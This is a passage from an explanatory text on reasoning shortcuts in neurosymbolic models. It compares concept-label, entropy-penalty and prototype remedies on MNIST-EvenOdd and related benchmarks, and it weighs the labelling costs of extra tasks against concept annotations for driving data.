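MNIST-EvenOdd, the benchmark of eight sums that a per-object extractor can fit in 36 ways, is a test of how well these calculations predict training. In theory, the values of 4 and 9 settle all the others, so Marconato and colleagues annotated only these two digits in their 2023 experiments. They also tried the penalty that spreads predictions over all concept values, called an entropy penalty, and the reconstruction penalty. The table gives F1 scores for concepts, averaged over ten runs:

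| Added to the sums | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy penalty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Labels and entropy penalty | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| Labels and both penalties | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

The labels alone barely helped, and each model family failed differently. DeepProbLog misclassified even the fours and nines it had labels for. Its F1 score on the sums was only 84.9, so it had not reached an optimum and the theory did not apply.

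The networks trained with the Semantic Loss learned to read 4 and 9 but misread most other digits, which explains their score of about 20.

The Logic Tensor Networks used only three digit values. Only two of the 36 readings use three values, and both misread every digit. Marconato and colleagues had found that the concept labels interfered with learning the sums, and they had chosen their settings mainly by accuracy on the sums, so the concept labels had a weight of only 0.01. Any positive weight rules out these two readings at the optimum, but such a small one does little to move training away from them.

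The entropy penalty helps because it raises the loss for readings that use only three values. It requires no annotations, but it was not enough by itself for any of the three families. Combined with the two labelled digits, it gave good concepts in two of them.

Using the labelled images as prototypes can also help, as in *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025). The network maps each image to a point in an abstract space, and a concept's prototype is the average position of its labelled images. The closer a new image is to a prototype, the higher the probability assigned to that concept. Training on the rules then moves an image mainly in relation to the prototypes it already resembles, whereas in an ordinary network it can push an unlabelled image towards any concept that gives the right task label.

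With one labelled image per concept, this method raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 score from 4% to 96% on MNIST-EvenOdd and from 25% to 94% on Kand-Logic, a task with geometric figures. Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that prototypes reduce the number of shortcuts if images of the same concept form separate clusters. Handwritten digits form such clusters fairly well, but complex traffic scenes may not. According to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, neither prototypes nor ordinary concept labels prevent all shortcuts on BDD-OIA.

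Replacing concept labels with a rule is riskier still. Takemura and Inoue repeated their experiment with upside-down digits, leaving the nines unlabelled instead of the sixes and relying on the rule to replace the missing labels. DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss, Logic Tensor Networks and NeurASP then recognised no nines at all. DeepStochLog recognised 96.2% of them and the matrix method 65.6%, but on USPS, another collection of handwritten digits, these figures fell to 10.7% and 19.4%.

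### When each option is cheaper

Suppose finding a set of tasks and writing their rules costs F. Each of n images then needs t task labels at a price of p each, or q concept labels at a price of c each. Ignoring computation, the tasks are cheaper if

F + n × t × p < n × q × c.

For a whole-input extractor on BDD-OIA, t is at least 20 and q is 21. Even if F is zero, the tasks are cheaper only if a task label costs less than about 1.05 times as much as a concept label. So extra tasks make sense there mainly when the labels come from existing records, or when annotating the concepts would require a specialist. They also make sense when a company needs the second task anyway. For example, a manufacturer building both cars and ambulances has to write both sets of rules and collect both sets of labels.

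With a per-object extractor, concept labels are usually the better choice if there are few kinds of object and people can recognise them easily. Adding products to MNIST-EvenOdd means labelling up to 6,720 training examples, while the prototype method needs ten labelled digits. In theory, two labelled products or two labelled digits would be enough. Marconato and colleagues tested joint training and concept labels on different data sets, so their 2023 experiments do not show which works better with so few labels.

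A developer can also combine extra tasks with concept labels, but an extra task doesn't always reduce the number of concept labels needed. In the toy data set with the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 2), sums and products together still leave four readings, and it takes two labelled digits, one from each pair, to find the correct one. The same two labels are enough with the sums alone, so adding the products doesn't reduce the number of concept labels needed here.

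Both options cost less if the developer does not need every concept to be correct. Marconato and colleagues note that some shortcuts do little harm, such as one that confuses two types of obstacle when the car must stop for either. They suggest annotating the concepts that would be dangerous to confuse, or designing tasks that separate them. For pedestrians and red lights, one yes/no label per image is enough to stop the network from missing pedestrians. The label can be a pedestrian annotation or a record of what an ambulance should do, whichever costs less.
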